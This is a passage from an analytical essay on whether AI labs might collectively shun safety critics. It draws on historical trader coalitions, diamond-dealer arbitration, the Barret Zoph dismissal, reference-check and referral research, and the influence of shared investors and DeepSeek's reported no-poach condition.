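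Greif also disagrees with Edwards and Ogilvie about Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn wrote that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would partner with him. Greif reads this as punishment by people whom Abūn had never harmed. Edwards and Ogilvie thought that Abūn's accusers had gone to a court of law and that the gossip only supplemented it. Greif answers that the word they read as "court" can mean any hall where people gather. He also quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network.

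By their 2012 article, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally, though they still denied that there was a coalition. According to Greif, they had also moved from calling the law the main means of enforcement to saying that the evidence was too thin to compare it with reputation. In a book on the same merchants, Goldberg (2012) describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms.

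Reputation could clearly hurt a trader, but we can't tell from one man's letters whether the group was punishing him or each merchant had stopped trusting him. A critic with three rejections likewise can't tell from them whether the labs are acting together or each distrusts him separately. Abūn's case also suggests that an accusation can do lasting harm even after the accused has answered it, perhaps because people have more reason to repeat a warning than a correction.

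In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori asked how people can keep cooperating when they rarely deal with the same partner twice. In one of his models, people know only about their own dealings. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone he meets, his victims do the same, and the group's cooperation eventually collapses. Fear of this collapse can keep everyone honest if the group is small and its members care enough about the future, but a single mistake can also trigger it.

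Cooperation is easier to sustain in another of Kandori's cases, where each person has a visible label of good or bad standing and everyone follows the same rule for changing it. In a boycott of critics, the labs would need labels as well as the critics, because a lab would have no reason to refuse a critic unless hiring one put the lab itself in bad standing.

Diamond dealers have a working system of this kind, which the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), a study of the New York Diamond Dealers Club. Members trade valuable stones on their word and must take disputes to the club's own arbitrators. The club keeps the arbitrators' decision secret as long as the loser complies. If he doesn't, it posts his picture in the trading hall with a notice of what he did and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. Few dealers can make a living after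 that. Many members also belong to the same close religious communities, so a dishonest dealer risks his standing there as well as his business.

### Whether labs could do the same

AI labs meet some of the conditions that helped these groups punish people. There are few labs, they deal with each other constantly, and they can see whom their rivals hire. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* describes the frontier labs as largely staffed by the same few hundred people. That number is far too low for all their employees, but it may be about right for people who have trained a frontier model from start to finish. The article notes that every hire in that group is visibly another lab's loss. If a lab hired a famous critic, its competitors would know within days.

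Labs don't agree on what counts as an offense, whereas every merchant wants to avoid a thief, whoever the last victim was. A researcher who told the press that one lab had skipped its safety tests has harmed that lab, but its rivals may be delighted. They have reason to fear her only if they skip tests too, or if her complaint applies to the whole industry, such as a belief that nobody should be building these systems.

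The labs also have no common body to settle disputed cases, such as when one lab calls a former employee a leaker and she says she reported a danger. The diamond club's arbitrators, by contrast, hear both sides before anyone's picture goes up, so members can trust that the person pictured broke a rule. Edwards and Ogilvie, drawing on the economist Avinash Dixit, note that group punishment requires information that travels quickly and accurately. Gossip about researchers may travel quickly, but a rival has good reason to doubt it when it comes from a company that wants its former employee to fail.

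A new lab that needs researchers and has few established staff to keep quiet gains almost nothing from a norm against hiring rivals' critics. If it can raise enough money to hire the people the big labs refuse, those refusals mostly help a new competitor.

On the whole, these conditions make labs more likely to avoid a critic independently than to punish one collectively. Self-fulfilling collective punishment, as in Greif's model, is still possible because it doesn't require any lab to act against its own interest.

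### What pulls a lab toward hiring her

The competition for researchers raises *A*, especially for stars. Axios reported that labs value the most sought-after researchers for their knowledge, their judgment about which ideas to pursue, and their experience running enormous experiments. One or two important hires can attract others, and a major departure can lead others to leave. A lab that refuses a star may therefore also miss out on several people who would have followed her.

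A reputation for safety also helps with recruiting, because top researchers consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly. Hiring a respected critic can help persuade them, and it is harder to fake than a blog post because she can resign and say why. If her arrival leads two other researchers to accept offers, and each is worth $1 million more than whoever would otherwise have taken the job, the lab gains $2 million, which offsets the whole expected cost in the earlier example. Jan Leike, who criticized OpenAI's priorities when he left in 2024, went on to lead safety research at Anthropic.

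Finally, a lab may gain from a rival's loss. The critic brings skills that the rival paid to develop, and if she left over safety, her move is also good publicity for her new employer. She can't legally hand over trade secrets, but she can use her general experience. Comparing two applicants' work would miss this gain, which could be large when the two labs are close competitors.

### What pulls a lab toward refusing her

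Fear of leaks is the most obvious reason to refuse. A frontier lab's staff know about unreleased models, security weaknesses and internal disagreements, and someone who has gone to reporters once could do so again. A lab can still hire her and reduce the risk by limiting what she can see. That works for an engineer on an ordinary product but badly for a safety researcher, whose job may be to examine the most secret models.

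A stock market listing can make the same scandal far more expensive. For a company worth $1 trillion, news that lowers the share price by 0.1% erases $1 billion of market value. If executives counted all of that as damage, an extra 3% risk would cancel the star's $30 million advantage. They probably shouldn't count all of it, because prices recover and some of the news would have come out anyway, but they may not make those adjustments in the weeks before a listing. The Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic had gone public.

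This kind of caution might also fade. A critic who gets no reply in the month before an offering might get one six months later, whereas labs following a shared norm would continue to exclude her.

A lab may also want to deter its own staff from speaking up, but whether it can depends mainly on what other labs do. Refusing outside critics sends a small signal, since employees will notice whom their lab hires. This may backfire, because safety staff who learn that their lab won't hire people who speak up might conclude that it has something to hide, and leave.

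A lab could have any of these reasons, but no lab appears to have publicly given one for turning down a particular critic.

### Barret Zoph and Thinking Machines

In January 2026 the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab dismissed the researcher Barret Zoph, its cofounder and chief technology officer, and accused him of misconduct. A competitor hired him the same day. Zoph had come from OpenAI, where Mira Murati, who runs the start-up, was formerly chief technology officer. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and was discussing a new round at a valuation of $50 billion.

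The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Murati discovered in the summer of 2025 that Zoph was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. He first denied it, then confirmed it. After a break from work, he returned in a technical role with fewer responsibilities, and Murati grew concerned about his productivity. At a meeting in January, Zoph and two others asked for Zoph to have more say in decisions, and Murati asked him why he hadn't been doing his job.

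Two days later, on January 14, Murati told an all-hands meeting that she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors, according to The Information. During the meeting, two more researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, posted on the company's Slack that they were quitting. Murati announced Zoph's departure publicly, and about an hour later Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that OpenAI had hired all three. Simo wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks," in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

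By then the press was reporting that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo responded in a memo to OpenAI's staff, which Kahn and Goldman quote: "We do not share these concerns." She wrote that Zoph told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday.

A source in WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* gave a different order of events, saying that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI, and that the company's leaders believed he had committed serious misconduct the year before. Around the time the company learned where he was going, it raised concerns internally that he had shared confidential information with competitors. Another source told WIRED that the departures also followed a long disagreement about what the company should build.

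Zoph said that Thinking Machines fired him only after learning that he was leaving. He added that the company had never told him the reason was performance or unethical conduct, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". It isn't clear from the public accounts who was right.

OpenAI had other reasons to want the three researchers. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to hurt a rival's fundraising, since investors dislike it when founders leave. The same person thought money explained most of the departures. At least one more Thinking Machines researcher followed them to OpenAI that week.

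Field (2026) reports in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* that Zoph left OpenAI again after five months running its sales of AI to businesses. Nobody explained the departure publicly. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026) report in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* that he joined Google DeepMind in August as vice president of research. Two frontier labs had now hired him since the dismissal, and anyone at either could have read the allegations.

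The case is good evidence against one strong version of the fear, that an accusation from one company's chief executive is enough to stop every other lab from hiring someone. OpenAI knew about the accusation, told its staff that it disagreed, and went ahead. If the labs had a general norm of respecting each other's dismissals, OpenAI's decision would have flagrantly breached it, as would DeepMind's seven months later.

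The Zoph case is much weaker evidence about safety critics. Thinking Machines accused Zoph of offenses against the company, and none of the reported allegations involved going to the press or a regulator about a danger. A lab can hire someone whom a rival accuses of talking to competitors without expecting him to denounce its safety tests. Zoph also had not criticized OpenAI or the industry in a way that might have worried his next employer.

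He was also an unusually valuable candidate whom both labs already knew. He had been a vice president at OpenAI and had spent six years at Google Brain, which later became part of DeepMind, so each lab could weigh what Murati said against its own experience of him. OpenAI had also been negotiating for weeks before the dismissal and only had to decide whether to complete a hire it already wanted. A little-known safety researcher applying to a lab where nobody has worked with her has none of these advantages. A manager there may have little to go on besides her published criticism and what her old boss says.

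## How references and referrals carry a critic's reputation

A manager who has never worked with a candidate will often ask someone who has about them. At a frontier lab, this can happen at almost any point in hiring, and the candidate rarely finds out.

### From first contact to final decision

OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists a resume review, introductory calls, one or more skills tests, and four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. Candidates should hear the decision within a week, and the recruiter may ask for references at that stage. Google DeepMind describes a similar process that takes 4–10 weeks. The table adds two steps that can come before an application, sourcing (recruiters look for people to approach) and referral (an employee recommends someone).

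| Stage | How a private opinion can enter | What the candidate learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | A recruiter mentions her name and an employee advises against her | Nothing, since she never applied |
| Referral | An employee declines to recommend her, or adds a warning | Perhaps that a friend refused, but not what he wrote |
| Resume review | A reviewer asks a colleague who used to work at her old lab | A rejection, or silence |
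| Interviews | An interviewer already knows her, or calls someone who does | Possibly a hint from the questions |
| References | A manager calls her referees, and also people she didn't name | Whom she named, but rarely what anyone said |
| Decision | Someone hears about the planned offer and objects | The outcome |

At Google DeepMind, a referral can come from a former colleague, a fellow alumnus or a friend, but that person must be able to vouch for the candidate's work and her "alignment to our mission and values". OpenAI also looks for alignment with its mission. A critic's friends may praise her work but hesitate to vouch for her alignment. An interviewer could treat her criticism as a sign of poor alignment, or could decide that the mission needs someone who risked her job over safety. Google DeepMind also talks to candidates about its culture near the end of the process, which gives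 a critic a chance to explain herself in person.

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers applicants in the United States, says the company may contact referees once it has decided to offer someone a job. The company also keeps comments on applicants by interviewers "or other employees", so the file can include comments from people who took no part in the interviews.

Applicants' accounts suggest that the timing of reference checks varies. One person who applied for an Anthropic fellowship wrote on Glassdoor that the company asked for two reference checks before the live interviews. Another applicant wrote anonymously on Glassdoor that they passed six interviews at Anthropic, moved on to reference checks and then heard nothing for 12 days. After the applicant sent three messages, a recruiter replied that the company had chosen someone else. Either a bad reference or a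 stronger candidate could explain the rejection.

The applicant probably never found out the reason for the rejection. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says the company can't give feedback on resumes or interviews. Rejected applicants may try again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have changed materially. A false remark could therefore keep someone from reapplying to that lab for a year, even if a colleague corrects it the following week.

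Some candidates can ask to see their files. OpenAI's *U.S. and Canada Privacy Policy for Employees, Applicants, Contractors, and Guests* (2023) says that California residents may have a right to a copy of their personal information and to know where it came from. Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice* for India promises that, where the law requires it, the company will tell applicants about screening results that could affect an offer and let them respond.

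These rights help mostly with things that somebody wrote down. xAI's *Recruitment Privacy Notice* counts opinions about a candidate as personal data, but only if a computer processes them or they belong in a structured filing system. An unrecorded remark over the phone meets neither condition, and a careful person with something damaging to say will probably say it that way.

### Named referees and private calls

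A formal reference comes either from someone the candidate named or from her old employer's human resources department. Many HR departments confirm only job titles and dates of employment. The company could face a defamation suit if it makes a damaging claim that turns out to be false. If a candid reference has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a suit that costs $1 million, the reference costs the company $1,000 on average, while the benefit goes to the hiring employer, quite possibly a competitor.

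An employer may know much more about a former employee than it discloses in a reference. OpenAI's *Global Privacy Notice for Employees, Applicants and Candidates* (2023) lists exit interviews and the reason for termination among the records the company may keep. The notice says that OpenAI uses personal data to answer reference requests when the person has named the company as a referee, but it does not say how much OpenAI discloses.

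Referees the candidate picks herself are usually more talkative, but she will pick people who like her. A manager who wants to know how she behaves in an argument learns little from either source, and so has good reason to seek a backchannel reference from someone she didn't name. A former colleague who gives one by phone leaves no letter for her to sue over, and neither the colleague nor the manager has any reason to tell her about the call. Fear of lawsuits thus pushes candid opinion into conversations the candidate can't hear or answer.

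A private reference can be more favorable to a critic than a formal one. A former colleague may say that the critic was right and her manager ignored her, but no human resources department would put that in writing. However, the person checking references tends to ask whoever is easiest to reach, and that person may hold a grudge or have heard about the dispute secondhand. Holloway's *Checking References*, a guide for recruiters, warns that employers often check references informally and that rushed checks can produce misleading or unfair results.

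No frontier lab appears to have published figures on how often its managers make such calls, or how many candidates they reject afterward.

### What the research on referrals covers

Most research on this subject measures what a positive recommendation does for an applicant. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) uses personnel data from nine large companies in call centers, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, although their skills looked similar to those of other applicants. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but they had fewer accidents in trucking and produced more patents in high technology.

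Those companies chose whom to hire, so their records can't fully separate the effect of a referral from the qualities of people who get one. Pallais and Sands dealt with this by doing the hiring themselves in *Why the Referential Treatment?* (2016), which reports three field experiments on the online labor platform oDesk (now Upwork). They hired some workers, asked them to recommend others, then hired both the people recommended and a random sample of applicants without a referral.

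According to J-PAL's summary, *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, referred workers were about 11 percentage points more likely than non-referred workers to submit their work and do so on time, and 20 points more likely to stay on. To test whether they were only trying to please the friend who recommended them, the researchers offered both groups another job under a different company's name and did not contact the referrers. The 173 referred workers who accepted still did better than the 92 non-referred workers who did. Letting referrers monitor their friends' work made no detectable difference.

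The recommendations helped predict who would do well, and the most useful ones came from good workers and people who knew the candidate well. A critic who has fallen out with her closest colleagues therefore loses the recommendations a new employer has most reason to trust.

More distant acquaintances can matter more for getting a job. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied which new connections it suggested to more than 20 million members. In the 2015 experiment, a new connection was more likely to lead to a job as the number of shared contacts rose to about ten, and less likely after that. Connections between people who rarely messaged each other also led to more jobs than those between people who messaged often.

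LinkedIn counted a connection as leading to a job if one member joined the other's company at least a year after they connected and at least a year after the other started there. Nobody recorded what the two told each other, or whether they discussed the job. If acquaintances pass on news of openings, they may well pass on warnings too, but the experiment could not detect a job that someone lost because of a warning.

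Employees also seem to like having a say in hiring. *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) tested referral programs in a grocery chain and found that they reduced staff turnover by 15%. Much of the reduction came from workers who had not been referred, and the best-supported explanation was that workers valued being involved in hiring. Lab employees who feel the same way might use their say to keep someone out, though the study did not test that.

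Reference letters are more relevant to critics because they can contain a lukewarm judgment. Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, sent South African employers 2,050 applications on behalf of real job seekers for entry-level work such as cleaning, driving and retail. Some applications included a letter in which a former employer rated the applicant's skills, while others from the same people did not. Including a letter raised the response rate from 4.2% to 6.7% and the interview request rate from 2.4% to 3.9%. Nearly all of the benefit went to women.

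Employers responded more often to applicants whose letters gave better ratings, except that top marks in every category didn't help, apparently because employers didn't believe them. The applicants with top marks had in fact done best on the researchers' aptitude test. Employers barely distinguished between high and low scorers who had no letter, but among applicants with letters, one who scored a standard deviation higher was 2.6 percentage points more likely to get a response.

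The experiment still provides little evidence about the effect of very negative references, because applicants chose their own referees and could keep a bad letter to themselves. Only 31% of those encouraged to get a letter returned one, and the average rating was 4.9 out of 6. But the researchers also interviewed employers and found that hiring managers typically call shortlisted candidates' former employers when they can and want to know why the job ended, which would be an awkward question for most critics.

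Even if nobody speaks against her, a critic can be hurt when her old manager declines to write a reference letter. In this experiment, applicants got responses 6.7% of the time with a letter and 4.2% without one, a drop of more than a third. The loss at a frontier lab would probably be smaller for someone with well-known publications, because an employer can learn far more from those than from a cleaner's resume.

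These studies suggest that employers act on what former colleagues tell them, but none measures the effect of an employee privately advising against an applicant.

### Who knows whom

Frontier researchers tend to know each other because many have moved between the same few companies, written papers together, or met through training programs. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, some of whom work at the labs. Participants then take jobs across the field, so someone who impressed or annoyed her fellow trainees may later find them working at several prospective employers.

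No one seems to have published a map of these relationships. Counting coauthors would be a poor substitute, since Google's technical report on its first Gemini models lists more than a thousand authors, most of whom can't know each other well.

A manager at Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI could probably find someone who has worked with a given DeepMind researcher. Zeki's data on job moves allow a rough estimate. Suppose eight of the researcher's close colleagues left last year and each chose a new employer independently, in the same proportions as DeepMind's other leavers. Anthropic took 25% of leavers, so the chance that at least one of the eight went there is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. The chance is 85% for Meta and 70% for OpenAI. Friends often move together, which would lower these figures, while colleagues who left in earlier years would raise them.

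That can help her if the rumor is false. Suppose ten people at the new lab have worked with her, and two of them repeat a false accusation that she leaked documents. The other eight know that she didn't. A manager who calls one of the ten at random has a 20% chance of hearing only the accusation. If he calls three, the chance that most of them repeat it is 7%.

But the chance that at least one of the three repeats it is 53%. More calls help her if the manager weighs the answers against each other, but hurt her if he rejects her over a single warning. He will probably put more effort into assessing a star than a researcher he can easily replace. The eight also have to know the facts firsthand. If they have only heard the same rumor, he may mistake three repetitions of it for three separate reports.

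### What a recruiter can simply read

Employers can learn about a critic's published objections without relying on a network. A recruiter can search for her name online, and OpenAI lists public sources among the places where it gets information about people's work history. Anthropic advises applicants who have written a thoughtful blog post to put it at the top of their resume, though it presumably didn't have posts about Anthropic in mind.

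Labs that each turn a critic down after reading the article she published are practicing independent avoidance. But publishing gives her one advantage over someone who objected only in meetings, because a manager can read her argument and judge it himself instead of relying on other people's descriptions.

A critic's former employer may also publicly announce why it dismissed her, even if it would tell a caller only her employment dates and job title. It might do so to reassure investors or answer her version of events. Prospective employers can then read the announcement without requesting a reference. OpenAI accused three safety researchers of sharing confidential material, which they dispute, and any lab considering hiring them can now read that accusation.

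How much a rival should learn from such an accusation depends on how readily companies make one. Suppose a lab publicly accuses 60% of the dismissed employees who leaked and 20% of those who didn't. An accusation then triples the odds that the person leaked, so a rival that initially put the chance at 5% should raise it to 14%. If labs accused innocent people as readily as guilty ones, the rival would have no reason to change its estimate.

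Even a modest change can decide whether a lab hires someone. In the earlier example of a $40 million scandal, a lab refused the replaceable researcher if she added more than 1.25 percentage points of risk. If a real leaker is 20 points more likely than the runner-up to cause a scandal, and someone who never leaked is no more likely, the accusation raises the replaceable researcher's added risk from 1 point to 2.7, and she loses the job. The strong researcher is still hired, because a lab acting alone would accept up to 12.5 points of added risk from her.

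A vague announcement may do more harm than a precise one. If a company says an employee sent a particular file to a particular reporter, she can show that she didn't. If it says only that it lost confidence in her, she has nothing definite to disprove, and each reader can imagine something different. She at least knows what the company said and can answer it in public, as Barret Zoph did.

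## What shared investors can do to a critic's prospects

Two labs whose staff barely know each other may still share an investor. That investor might have heard about a critic from her old boss, or met her when she tried to raise money, and can call the head of either lab. Several of the largest investors in frontier AI now hold stakes in competing companies, which economists call *common ownership*.

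### Who owns more than one lab

After Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if converted into shares. Seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. The table combines these figures with the companies' own earlier announcements.

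| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other interest in AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | Up to $50 billion, announced February 2026 | Trains its own models |
| Google | 13.7% | None announced | Owns Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced November 2025, plus stock at the listing | About 27% in October 2025, before later funding rounds | Trains its own models |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced November 2025, plus $10 billion at the listing | $30 billion, announced February 2026 | Has invested in xAI |

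Some venture capital firms also own stakes in several labs. Sequoia Capital, for example, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever's start-up SSI.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained some consultation and control rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. They also warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to engineering talent. They were concerned with competition between companies rather than the treatment of individual employees.

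### Why a shared owner might want her refused

Hiring the strong researcher from the earlier example would bring a new lab $3 million, after allowing for the risk of a scandal. Suppose the new lab's refusal to hire her would be worth $10 million to her old lab, because the old lab's staff would see what happens to people who speak up. The new lab would hire her if it considered only its own interests. But an investor with 10% of each lab would lose $300,000 on the new lab and gain $1 million on the old one if she were refused, so it would prefer that the new lab turn her away.

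The $10 million figure is generous. In the earlier five-lab example, if one lab refuses to hire her, her chance of getting at least one offer falls from 83% to 76%, which would hardly frighten anyone. To deter critics, the investor would probably need stakes in most of the labs and some way to influence whom they hire.

In the standard theory of common ownership, managers try to please the shareholders who vote, and so give some weight to the profits of other companies those shareholders own. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out a formula for this weight in 2000. Let *v* be a shareholder's fraction of the lab's votes, *s* its stake in the lab and *r* its stake in a rival. Adding up over all shareholders, the manager values a dollar of the rival's profit at

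κ = Σ*vr* / Σ*vs*

dollars of the lab's own. The lab then hires the critic only if she is worth more to it than κ × $10 million.

Suppose the shared investor has 10% of the new lab's shares and votes, and a founder with no stake in the old lab has the rest. Then κ is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012. The old lab's $10 million counts for about $120,000 in the new lab's decision, and the critic gets the job. If 900 small shareholders with 0.1% each replace the founder, κ rises to 0.92 and the critic doesn't get the job. If the shared investor has no votes, κ is zero.

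In the second case, the theory implies that an investor with a tenth of the votes gets nearly everything it wants because the other shareholders are small. That result depends on strong assumptions, since in practice the manager may not know what that investor wants, or may not care.

The best-known evidence comes from airlines, many of which have the same large asset managers as shareholders. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that ticket prices were 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. They found that the correlation with prices came from the airlines' market shares, which partly determine the original study's measure of common ownership, and not from who owned or controlled the airlines. Market shares and prices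 affect each other, so they could move together even if shareholders had no influence.

How the influence would work is also disputed. Schmalz and other colleagues reported in 2023 that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance in industries with more common ownership. Such pay would weaken competition even if no investor asked executives to hold back. This explanation fits poorly with a lab whose founders own a large part of it, since they have a strong incentive to hire the best researchers themselves.

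Even if the airline result is right, it concerns prices that a company sets across whole routes. Whether shared owners affect a decision about one job applicant is a separate question that depends on what those owners can do.

### Passing on an opinion

Venture investors often help their companies recruit, so the head of a lab might well ask one about a candidate. A useful warning earns the investor goodwill and protects its stake. In the earlier example, hiring the replaceable critic would cost a lab a net $1.5 million, so keeping her out is worth $150,000 to an investor that owns 10% of the lab.

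The warning changes the outcome only if the lab didn't already know about her, perhaps because she objected only in internal meetings. In that case, the investor probably learned about her in confidence from her old lab. If it repeats what it heard, it could lose that lab's trust, and perhaps a place in the next funding round, which is a lot to risk for $150,000.

Investors sometimes learn of an employee's plans before her employer does. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), a Chinese report on why DeepSeek's staff rarely start companies, quotes a headhunter who says that some senior employees at big technology companies use intermediaries to ask venture capitalists how much money they could raise. They do this before resigning, and stay if the answer disappoints them. An employee who does this has let investors know that she is thinking of leaving. The headhunter doesn't say that anyone passed such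 news on to an employer, and an investor known for doing so would soon stop hearing from founders.

### Declining to fund her company

A critic whom no lab will hire could start her own company, if investors will back her. An investor in her old lab may refuse because it wants to stay on good terms with the lab's chief executive, or because her company might take business from one it already has a stake in. By refusing, it risks missing out on a company as successful as Anthropic.

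Venture networks can keep outside firms out of a market. *Networking as a Barrier to Entry and the Competitive Supply of Venture Capital* (2010), by Yael Hochberg, Alexander Ljungqvist and Yang Lu, found that about a third fewer outside firms entered local US markets where ties among the established venture firms were one standard deviation stronger. The established firms also appeared to shun any member of their group that helped an outsider enter. Labs upholding a norm against hiring critics would similarly have to punish a lab that hired one.

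The outsiders in that study were rival investors, not founders with a bad reputation. Founders suffered indirectly, because established firms paid less for stakes in startups when they faced less competition. A critic raising money in such a market might get poor terms for the same reason as other founders.

Several people who left OpenAI after a conflict raised large sums, partly from OpenAI's own investors. Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023 and left the following May. By September 2024 his company, SSI, had raised $1 billion from investors including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, both of which had backed OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction, and Microsoft, OpenAI's most important early corporate backer, later agreed to invest in Anthropic. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and he went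 on to raise money for an investment fund.

These cases show that investors do not generally refuse to fund people who fell out with OpenAI. But Sutskever was among the most famous researchers in the field, and investors expected to make money from the company he was founding. A safety researcher who wants to set up an independent testing group may have little to offer a venture capitalist, whether or not she criticized her last employer.

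### Writing hiring conditions into a deal

The clearest known case of a lab using investors to restrict where its staff can go is DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, China. The company relied on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, until it sought outside investors in 2026. The Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff* reported that DeepSeek wanted to keep employees who held stock options, after several had left for rivals. The Information reported that the company was also motivated by alarm at Anthropic's Mythos model.

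In May, Liang spent almost four hours talking to investors online. According to a transcript that later circulated, he called a stable team DeepSeek's greatest core interest, perhaps its only one, and said the company would certainly build artificial general intelligence if everyone stayed. He then offered to help anyone, even competitors, on one condition, but the transcript breaks off before he finishes stating it. DeepSeek has not confirmed the text. However, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily, reports that an institution that invested in the company vouched for the record of the meeting.

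According to GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026), a media outlet affiliated with the Chinese technology publisher 36Kr had by then reported that Liang required investors to agree not to recruit DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to set up competing ventures. GMT Eight adds that nobody had independently verified the report. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* describes the condition as a ban on poaching staff or *funding* competing spinouts.

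Once someone has resigned, an investor who promised only not to encourage her could still fund her, but one who promised not to fund her could not. Neither account reproduces a contract, so it isn't clear which promise the investors made, how long it lasts or what happens if they break it.

The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Tech Buzz China counts roughly 100 institutions and individuals as participants. Most are purely financial investors, and a promise not to recruit researchers would hardly restrict them. But Tencent, which reportedly put in 10 billion yuan, has its own AI lab and had hired Wang Bingxuan, an author of DeepSeek's first model, months earlier. If Tencent made the promise, DeepSeek's staff lost one of their most likely next employers.

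They kept others. ByteDance, which hired the DeepSeek researcher Guo Daya in April on a package reportedly worth nearly 100 million yuan a year, isn't among the investors Tech Buzz China names. Alibaba, Sequoia and Hillhouse reportedly stayed out of the round, so they made no such promise.

Hardly anyone has left DeepSeek to found a company, but this is poor evidence that the condition works. As 冯 points out, researchers who left before the round mostly joined other companies or went back to universities. DeepSeek has few layers of management, so it produces few of the well-known executives whom investors like to back. Its senior staff also now hold valuable options. Turnover was already low, too. Tech Buzz China found that only 25 of the 391 people who had signed DeepSeek's technical papers had left.

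Nothing in these reports suggests that Liang was trying to punish critics. The condition applies equally to a star employee who wants more money and an engineer who thinks the models are unsafe, so it is a no-poach agreement between a company and its investors rather than a blacklist. It could still hurt a DeepSeek critic, who would have fewer places to go than a critic at a lab without such an agreement.

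Liang could ask for so much because investors badly wanted to take part. According to Tech Buzz China, he and affiliated entities kept 84% of the economic interest and all the votes, and other investors agreed not to sell for five years. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that in July, after remarks from the May meeting had spread online, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was pausing its second round. A lab in that position can impose conditions on its investors, who have little power to tell it whom to hire.

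OpenAI had used similar leverage two years earlier. In October 2024, the Financial Times and Reuters reported that OpenAI, while raising $6.6 billion, had asked investors not to back certain rivals. Reuters named Anthropic, xAI, SSI, Perplexity and Glean. Former OpenAI staff or cofounders had helped start the first four, so the request particularly affected people who had left the company. But it covered funding, not hiring, and the inclusion of Glean, which makes workplace search software, suggests that OpenAI chose the companies because they were competitors, not because they were critics.

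Altman later gave a narrower account in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He denied a general ban and said that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors, which he called standard practice. Whatever OpenAI asked for, it didn't stop Microsoft and Nvidia, which both took part in the 2024 round, from committing up to a combined $15 billion to Anthropic 13 months later.

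### Pressing managers from the boardroom

An investor with a board seat can question the chief executive about a controversial hire and, with enough allies, replace the chief executive. But boards seldom discuss individual researchers, and an investor has good reason not to press a founder about one, since doing so would leave it with less influence over strategy. An investor can also find it hard to hold a board seat at one lab and stakes in others. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his other AI investments.

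When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no vote on the decision, but it offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. This is good evidence that an investor without a board seat can help decide who runs a lab. It is much weaker evidence about what investors can do to critics, because Microsoft was offering people jobs rather than blocking them, and its offer was powerful mainly because the staff wanted Altman back.

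At Anthropic, the largest outside investors have little formal power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes and that an entity for the founders was expected to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Amazon's and Google's shares add nothing to κ in the formula above. The two companies could still put pressure on Anthropic because they supply it with computing power, but they would be risking a huge customer over one employee.

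Google's experience suggests that even a large stake gives an investor little influence over a company's hiring. Google already had a stake in Anthropic when John Jumper and many other Google DeepMind researchers left to work there. If it could have steered Anthropic's hiring, it would probably have tried to keep those researchers. It may have minded losing them less than another rival would, though, since its 13.7% stake returns about 14 cents of every dollar of value they add to Anthropic.

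## Documented blacklists and hiring pacts in other industries

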